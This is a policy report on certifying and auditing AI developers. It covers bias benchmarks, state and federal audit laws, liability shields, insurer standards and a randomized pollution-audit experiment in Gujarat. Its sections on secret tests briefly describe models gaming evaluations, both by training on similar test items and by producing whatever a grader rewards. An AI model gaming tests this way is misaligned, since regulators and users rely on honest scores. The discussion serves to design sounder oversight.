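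The two methods can rate the same model differently. A chatbot that echoed angry liberals and angry conservatives equally could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it would treat both sides alike, but badly on OpenAI's, which penalizes amplification. Neither method scores factual accuracy separately. Anthropic's checks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, which is a questionable goal when the evidence favors one of them.

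OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models were about 30 percent less biased than their predecessors, and that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The second figure depends on how rarely people ask about politics, as OpenAI acknowledged. If only one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10 percent of the political ones could be biased.

On Anthropic's main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Anthropic's two models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. However, Anthropic ran its models with their usual background instructions, which it had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic disclosed this and noted that such instructions can appreciably affect the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly be due to this difference.

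Using Claude as the judge seems to be a smaller problem. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent. But two models can apply the same instructions consistently even if the instructions define bias badly. Anthropic wrote that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

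These measures may have commercial value. In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order barring "woke" AI from federal contracts, and *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggests that the timing of OpenAI's publication may not have been a coincidence. Under the order, models that agencies buy must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office must let vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as background instructions, specifications and evaluations. In its December 2025 guidance, the office asked agencies to collect such documents but did not prescribe a benchmark or a passing score.

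Vendors can therefore submit their own measures as evidence, but a good score is not proof of compliance under the order or the guidance. An agency can still cancel a contract if it finds that a model breaks the rules, and the order calls for contracts that make the vendor pay the cost of removing the model. But an agency without its own test would struggle to dispute a vendor's figures. Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions for its test, so an agency could run it on any company's model. OpenAI's post included only sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions.

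## Third-party certification and protection from liability

A public agency that cannot test a company's model itself could rely on an outside body to do it. Several American laws and bills would have governments license or designate private independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against safety criteria. A developer that passes could receive a certificate, and some proposals add protection from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an exchange promoted by the organization Fathom, in which companies that volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety gain protection from some liability.

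How much the public gains depends on five decisions: who writes the safety criteria, who licenses the IVO, who selects it for each job, who pays it, and how much legal protection its certificate gives. A bad decision on one can undo good decisions on several others. For example, if a government licenses several competent IVOs but lets the developer choose among them, the developer can hire the most lenient.

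California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315 became law in 2026, but two federal measures are still proposals. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee.

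| Measure | Who writes the criteria? | Who licenses the verifier? | Who selects it? | Who pays it? | What is its work worth in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 in March 2025 (replaced) | IVO | State attorney general | Developer, if it wants a certificate | Not stated | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as signed (law) | IVO proposes its methods, and the state sets criteria for IVOs | Government Operations Agency | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
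| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developer, in its own framework | No license required | Developer | Developer | Evidence for the attorney general, who alone can enforce the act |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | IVO proposes its methods, and the Commerce Department approves them | Commerce Department | Developer | Developer | Protects the IVO from most lawsuits, but not the developer |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federal center sets standards of practice | The same center | Developer | Developer | Center can refer findings for enforcement |

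Virginia and Connecticut have taken smaller steps. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Virginia's legislature told officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a system of IVOs. The state has therefore not yet settled any of the five points. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says legislators will probably consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. Connecticut's SB 5 includes a pilot program.

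### From a complete defense to one piece of evidence

State senator Jerry McNerney's first version of SB 813 offered developers the most protection from liability. Under LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), a private body would write its own plan for auditing developers and submit it to the attorney general, who could accept or reject the plan but not modify it. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would give the defendant an affirmative defense, which would defeat a claim even if the defendant had been careless, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

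The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable. The analysis adds that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about one could make any resulting harm seem intentional. Competing certifiers would also have a reason to lower their standards to attract clients.

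McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Suppose a certified medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose, and the patient's family finds emails showing that the developer knew about the error. The family would probably have lost under the original defense, because ignoring a flaw is different from intending to hurt someone, but the emails could overcome the presumption. Plaintiffs have to prove carelessness in a negligence suit anyway, so the presumption protected developers far less than the original defense.

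Technology trade groups opposed even the early version of SB 813, which offered the full defense. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it shut industry out of the certifying bodies. Regulated firms therefore did not write that version to protect themselves. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organizations would qualify. A coalition of advocacy groups doubted that anyone in the United States except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements.

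Later versions of SB 813 gave industry a larger role in setting the criteria. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said that under the version the state senate passed, IVOs made up of AI industry experts, academics and government officials would set the standards and certify developers against them. By June 2026 the bill instead gave this task to a seven-member state commission, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposed replacing another member, the president of the state accountancy board, with an accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience in AI assurance. This change would have given a profession that sells audits a role in writing the standards for them.

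The legislature dropped the commission before the senate approved the final text by 37 votes to 0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating IVOs, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and metrics. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law does not require them to include consumers. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses as long as the amount does not depend on the result.

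If someone sues over harm from an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under a standard identified through this process is relevant to the case but does not decide it. Read literally, the clause covers only the fact of the audit, not its findings, so a developer could try to cite an audit that went badly. The plaintiff could respond with the findings, but only after obtaining them. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The clause probably changes little, except that a company no longer has to argue that its audit is relevant.

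Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it did not want a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

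### Illinois audits developers against their own promises

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, developers of frontier models with $500 million or more in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

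But the law largely copies California's SB 53, so the developer still writes the promises that the auditor checks. The auditor may have to report that a developer has complied even if the developer promised very little.

The developer also decides what to redact from the report before publishing it and sending it to the state, though it must give reasons. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

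### The FRONTIER Act asks whether the promises are good enough

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months. The June draft would have applied the IVO requirement to every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

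The bill itself defines what counts as adequate. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model will almost certainly bring $50 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected harm of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 1 in 100 would calculate $100 billion and fail it. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, so the IVO's choice of method could decide the result. The definition also allows gains to a company's customers and shareholders to offset risks to everyone else.

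The Commerce Department would license an IVO only after finding every part of the IVO's plan adequate. It would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to report problems.

Developers would have less reason to act on it. They could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports. The section on IVOs does not expressly require them to carry out the IVO's recommendations, though regulations might. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

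Unlike early versions of SB 813, the bill gives its legal protection to the IVO. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no immunity for developers and says the bill would preserve generally applicable state laws, which presumably include negligence law. But victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO for a careless assessment. They would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct.

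One sensible reason for this immunity is that a firm earning a few million dollars from an assessment could not pay for a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage, and it might refuse the work if it were liable. But supporters of AI auditing often compare it to financial auditing, where mistakes can ruin the auditor. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the state bills, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. Business groups opposing AB 1405 also argued that AI auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a negligent IVO could lose its license and reputation, but the victims of a catastrophe could not recover damages from it.

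The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors name Illinois's law as a target, so the audits due to start there in 2028 might never happen.

### What the companies have proposed

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reportedly held talks about an industry standards body. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and fines them. They cannot choose a lenient inspector, as AI developers might among competing independent verification organizations (IVOs). Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange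 Commission, reviews its rules. An AI standards body would give the industry the power to write rules without these checks if membership were voluntary and no agency oversaw the body.

On September 29 the White House released a Joint Commitment with some of the largest AI companies. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the commitment does not define who is qualified to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could say it had kept the commitment whether it gave a skeptical team full access or hired the consultants who designed its controls and limited them to a narrow question. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from the stricter qualifications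 the article recommends, but the criticism applies regardless of which firms do the assessments.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also proposed laws. Anthropic wants developers to hire independent evaluators who could publish their disagreements with a company's risk report, and its chief executive has called for blocking the release of models that fail safety tests. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation includes third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

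### Who has the capacity to verify

Governments would struggle to do this work alone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers too small for systematic testing. Private bodies can often pay specialists more and revise a test faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for this flexibility, because the Act licenses IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors could examine confidential information and publish conclusions that the public can trust, as they do in other industries.

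But private bodies have not shown that they can evaluate frontier models either. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no institution, public or private, has done so at scale. Even a member of Fathom, writing in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, concedes that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. This is a problem of construct validity, which a license would not solve.

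The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites the narrow scope of New York City's Local Law 144 as an example. The FRONTIER Act is narrow in a different way, because its IVOs assess only catastrophic risk. A favorable report would not show whether a chatbot discriminates or encourages suicide, but a company sued over either might still cite the report as evidence that it is generally careful.

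ARI (2026) proposes a compromise in which accredited private verifiers could help with examinations, but the government would remain the backstop and only it could impose binding consequences. This would make it harder for a private certificate to replace the government's judgment. It would also require the government to hire enough experts to recognize when a verifier is wrong.

Some organizations in this debate offer legislators useful expertise but would also profit from private verification, so they have a financial reason to prefer it to a larger public agency. Fathom has welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of independent verifiers. In 2025, it had told California legislators that it was qualified to be one. Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, supported SB 813. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators so that they do not depend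 on the developers they assess.

### When the certifier also sells insurance

Insurers have also begun to write AI standards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers insurance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and publishes a standard for them called AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the accountants' professional body, AICPA, have announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and related controls. The offering includes quarterly retesting, which should catch some problems that appear after an agent changes.

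An insurer has a better reason than most certifiers to be accurate, because if it certifies and insures a dangerous product, it has to pay the claims. American fire insurers set a good precedent by supporting Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. But fires are common enough for insurers to learn which precautions work, and insurance covers much of the damage. The catastrophes that frontier AI laws address are too rare for insurers to learn from in this way, and insurance would not cover much of the damage.

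Policy limits also weaken the insurer's incentive. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.10 to 0.05 percent. It is worth the cost because it prevents $500,000 in expected damage. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million saves only $25,000 in expected claims, so it has little financial reason to put the safeguard in its standard. It also has little financial reason to require safeguards against harms the policy excludes.

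The insurer would also benefit if courts treated its standard as evidence of reasonable care. Certified customers would lose fewer lawsuits, and the insurer would pay fewer claims, even if the standard did nothing to prevent accidents. California's SB 813 could have this effect, because it would have courts treat an audit under a state-identified standard as relevant. If an insurer wrote that standard, a victim's lawyer may have to argue against a document written by the company that would pay the damages.

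## Design choices that keep a definition open to challenge

Industry experts can help write a safety definition without shielding firms from regulation, as long as outsiders can challenge it. Whether outsiders can do so depends on who drafts the definition, how much weight it carries in court, what regulators measure, who picks and pays the auditors, and who can change the text later. Only the choice of how to hire auditors is supported by a large field experiment. The evidence for the others is weaker and includes the episodes in insurance, hiring and European standards.

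### Name the harm before choosing the metric

If experts choose the metric first, the law may cover only the harms that the metric detects. American rate laws banned "unfairly discriminatory" prices without naming a harm, which left actuaries free to define fairness by cost. The EU's AI Act named risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the European Commission had grounds to reject a standard that measured risk to the company instead. A legislature worried about hiring software could require that the software not reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men, then ask experts how to measure qualifications. But legislators may fail to foresee a harm, and amending a statute usually takes longer than revising a standard.

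Drafters should also disclose who pays them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale has written a test called DualChem to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. CAISSI is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49 percent stake in it in 2025. The test may still be excellent, but people who know about these ties can check whether it favors particular companies.

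A disclosure rule that covered only businesses would miss many of the organizations that often cite their own work. Tran and colleagues counted these self-citations in comments on federal AI proposals and found that 38 of the 779 organizations accounted for 55 percent of them. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

Paying public-interest groups to take part could help, and the money would probably do more good if it covered experts' time in the groups that write the first draft. Paying for more comments probably wouldn't help, because public-interest groups already cite more evidence than businesses do, and influence seems to depend on other things. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also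 cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The EU pays four organizations to do this for product standards. Under California's Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance initiative, consumer advocates who intervene in a rate case and make a substantial contribution can recover reasonable fees from the insurer seeking the new rate. This rewards useful work, but advocates have to finance it first and may earn more from a longer dispute. With a fixed grant, the government has to decide in advance who speaks for the public.

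### Make compliance evidence, not immunity

A developer loses much of its reason to fix anything a standard omits if meeting that standard gives it immunity from lawsuits. Suppose a certified developer discovers a flaw the standard does not mention, and fixing it would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million in expected injuries. If the certificate blocks lawsuits, the developer saves $1 million by doing nothing. If the certificate is only evidence of care, and victims would recover half their losses, the developer can expect to pay $2.5 million for leaving the flaw in place, so it has a reason to fix it.

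American courts have long treated industry practice as evidence rather than proof of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios for weather reports, even though most tugs did not carry radios. Under a 1966 federal law, meeting a car safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, although the Supreme Court has blocked some lawsuits that conflicted with a standard. Carmakers have stayed in business without full immunity, which suggests that AI developers could too.

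Firms still have a legitimate need for certainty. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that AI companies would volunteer for verification to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Juries judge a decision after an accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. A small company that cannot predict the verdict might withhold a useful product, while a large one can afford the lawyers and insurance.

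One compromise is to protect a compliant firm from government fines but not from lawsuits by people it injures. A regulator that approved a method should not punish a firm for using it, but the victims never agreed to the method. Firms would have less certainty than they would with full immunity, and the largest costs of a disaster would probably come from lawsuits.

Any protection should also lapse if the firm withheld important facts or learned of a danger and did nothing. If the rule considered only what a firm knew, it would encourage firms not to look for dangers, a problem that California's Senate Judiciary Committee saw in the first version of SB 813. The rule should therefore also cover dangers that the required tests would have revealed. A firm that reports a problem promptly could keep its protection for a short period while it works on a fix.

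### Measure outcomes and keep some questions secret

A company that can choose its metric has a reason to choose one it passes. Requiring several metrics makes this harder but creates two problems. Some fairness metrics conflict, so no company can satisfy all of them. A good product can also fail by chance. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. A law could instead make one metric binding and require companies to publish their results on the others. Critics could then use those results to argue that the legislature chose the wrong metric.

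Regulators also need outcome data because a firm can keep good records, like those Colorado requires of insurers, and still get bad results. But outcome data are less useful for rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a product with 50,000 users has about a 61 percent chance of showing no cases. The rarer a harm is, the more regulators have to rely on tests and process records rather than outcome data.

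Developers should not see all the tests in advance, because training on similar cases can improve a score without making a model safer elsewhere. The federal standards agency NIST has a program that tests models that participants submit voluntarily, using unseen data in a closed environment. It launched in July 2026 with image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Regulators could use the same method to test for dangerous behavior, which these tasks do not cover.

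A regulator could compare a model's results on public and secret questions. Suppose the model misbehaves on 1 percent of 1,000 public questions and 4 percent of 1,000 secret ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator would have good reason to ask what the developer trained the model on.

Secret tests conflict with the principle that people should be able to read the rules they have to follow. Schools handle a similar conflict by telling students the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam questions. A regulator could publish the harm it is testing for, the kinds of tasks, the scoring method and the pass mark. It could also publish old questions when it replaces them, though questions about weapons might have to stay secret permanently. An independent reviewer could see the current questions and hear complaints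 that some are wrong or unfair.

Publishing the scoring method carries some risk, because models may learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. But a developer cannot contest a rule it has never seen, so the risk is worth taking when a test result can lead to a fine or stop a release.

The US government has kept much more than the test questions secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the framework they use to test frontier models. The government then released 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes as revealing very little. Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder, but if the criteria are secret too, the public can't judge whether the government applies them consistently.

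### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The rules already included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and government certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

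The audit system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about $510 for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about $850. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Auditors and people at the plants said that a plant could buy a report for even less.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Random selection put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

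1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $950 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,115 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $745. The average stayed the same.

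Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
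| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the result does not come from better auditors choosing to join the new system.

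About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system, a drop that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. Most of the improvement came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, so many of the worst polluters improved without becoming compliant. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Capping a few very high readings from the old system reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though other samples from the same plants suggest that the readings were real.

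The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because the plants received all four together. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

Increasing government inspections had much less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the study's funders, gives preliminary results from a related experiment that raised inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year. The extra inspections led to more citations but did not significantly increase costly penalties or reduce pollution.

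The researchers estimated that proper audits and back-checks cost about $580 more per plant each year. They valued the fall in pollution at around $7,275 per plant, but considered both figures too uncertain to show that the new system benefited society overall.

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, and the High Court agreed in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reviewing reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker package than the one the experiment tested. Duflo and colleagues had warned that without monitoring, side payments could easily undermine higher fees. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them.

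### What may not transfer to AI

Random assignment worked in Gujarat with 34 to 42 audit firms in a given year. If only three organizations can evaluate a frontier model, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the job, and the developer could try to win over all three with consulting contracts or job offers. A public body could exclude auditors with recent financial ties to the developer, but then it might have nobody left to assign.

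AI auditors also need deeper access than pollution auditors. They may have to read confidential research, run unreleased models or learn how safeguards work, and every extra auditor is another possible source of leaks. A developer would therefore have better grounds than a textile plant to object to an auditor chosen by lottery. To reduce that risk, the law could require security clearances and keep auditors with the same developer for a few years, although long assignments make it easier to become friendly with the client. Under Europe's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must already give outside evaluators free access to test them, according to Fortune (2026).

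Back-checks, in which a second auditor repeats the first one's test, are also harder for AI than for pollution. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its users. If the first auditor's test is flawed, repeating it will produce the same wrong result.

AI auditors may be easier to test than pollution auditors. The economist David Rahman has proposed testing monitors by secretly changing what they are supposed to detect, for example by adding $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. Duflo and colleagues call this impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to encourage some plants to pollute more. With AI, researchers could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model used only for the test and see whether the auditor finds it. An auditor who passes this test could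 still miss natural flaws, but one who repeatedly fails it should not be certifying models.

Gujarat's auditors also had a fixed legal limit to compare their readings with, and the regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity. An AI auditor who accurately reports that a developer has met its own weak threshold does little for the public. Accurate reports might also not change a developer's behavior if no official can act on them.

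### Put a public body in charge of revisions

A private group that controls a definition can change or withdraw the text that public officials rely on, as casualty actuaries did with their ratemaking principles in 2020. A public body should therefore control the legally binding version. The private group could still revise its own document, but the changes would have no legal force until the public body published and approved them.

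If a definition has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must act to renew it. Evaluators also have a practical reason to want an expiry date. In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Slone, 2026), guests from the testing company UL Solutions and the AI assurance group PACT AI discuss why evaluating AI cannot be a one-time exercise. The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. Arizona's findings that an insurance market is not competitive expire within a year, so delay favors insurers. If firms' protection expired instead, they would have a reason to help the regulator finish its review on time. Companies would need notice before a standard expired because redesigning a product takes time.

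Outsiders also need a way to force a review before the expiry date. US federal law already lets anyone petition an agency to change a rule, but it sets no fixed deadline for an answer. The right would be more useful if agencies had to answer by a deadline and give reasons. Companies can afford to file more petitions than consumer groups can, so the agency should publish every petition and let others respond.

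Public control does not guarantee independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A president could press such a body to favor or punish particular companies. Fixed terms for its leaders, published reasons for its decisions and judicial review would help protect its independence, but courts may limit how far Congress can protect officials from the president.

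### Three proposals for organizing the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse, funded partly by an opt-in industry fee, would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers, so auditors could no longer attract clients by promising a good report. The memo argues that private auditors under government oversight are now more important because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise.

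However, a developer that expects a bad result might not opt in. Gujarat's plants had no such choice because the law required them to submit audits. Congress could make participation compulsory, or let developers use an audit in court only if the clearinghouse had assigned the auditor.

The British government has concentrated on building the market for AI assurance, which covers ways of measuring and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling it. They contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and the roadmap estimated that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market. More of them would make random assignment easier, but growth alone would not make them honest. Gujarat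 had plenty of auditors, and competition pushed their fees below the cost of doing the job. The Labour government of Keir Starmer, which published the roadmap, has since left office.

Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that compete to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, but the proposal does not let companies set their own goals. Clark and Hadfield argue that this makes it different from self-regulation, and that competition would attract the money and talent governments lack.

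They also recognize that companies could capture their regulators. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings and private certification of medical devices and legal regulation in Britain as more hopeful examples. AI adds another difficulty, because a government cannot easily set a target for a catastrophe that has never happened.

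How the government pays private regulators could determine whether a market for their services works. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to be careful. Both groups gradually copy whichever strategies bring the highest payoffs.

Suppose the government offers $3 million per company, good methods cost $1 million, a careless regulator detects nothing, and AI companies are careful only when their regulator is.

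| Payment rule | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $2 million | $3 million |
| Bounty for catching unsafe behavior | −$1 million | $0 |
| Fee unless the regulator misses unsafe behavior | $2 million | $0 if the government notices |

Paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe behavior defeats itself, because a careful regulator deters that behavior and so earns nothing. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have found. The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat worked in a similar way, because every auditor received a fee but inaccurate ones earned less.

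This arrangement depends on the government noticing mistakes. If it notices a fraction q of them, a careless regulator in the example can expect to earn 3 × (1 − q) million dollars. Being careful pays better only if:

2 > 3 × (1 − q), so q > 1/3

The government would have to catch more than a third of the failures that careless regulators miss. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, it might never observe enough real failures to do that, so it would need to plant flaws or run its own evaluations. A regulatory market would still need a public agency with considerable technical skill. The model also omits bribery and personal relationships, and it assumes that the government can force AI companies to take part.

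### Redrafting one weak clause

A bill might provide that "a developer that meets recognized industry standards is presumed to have taken reasonable care". A presumption is weaker than immunity, but this clause doesn't specify who recognizes the standards, which harms they must cover or who checks that the developer met them. A company whose chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide might cite its compliance with a cybersecurity standard to claim this presumption.

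A better version would read:

1. The state AI agency may designate a standard for a harm that this act names. It must first publish the drafters' names, employers and sources of funding.
2. If someone sues over that harm, the court may consider compliance with the designated standard as evidence of reasonable care. Compliance does not create a presumption.
3. The agency may not fine a developer for using a method that the standard required at the time.
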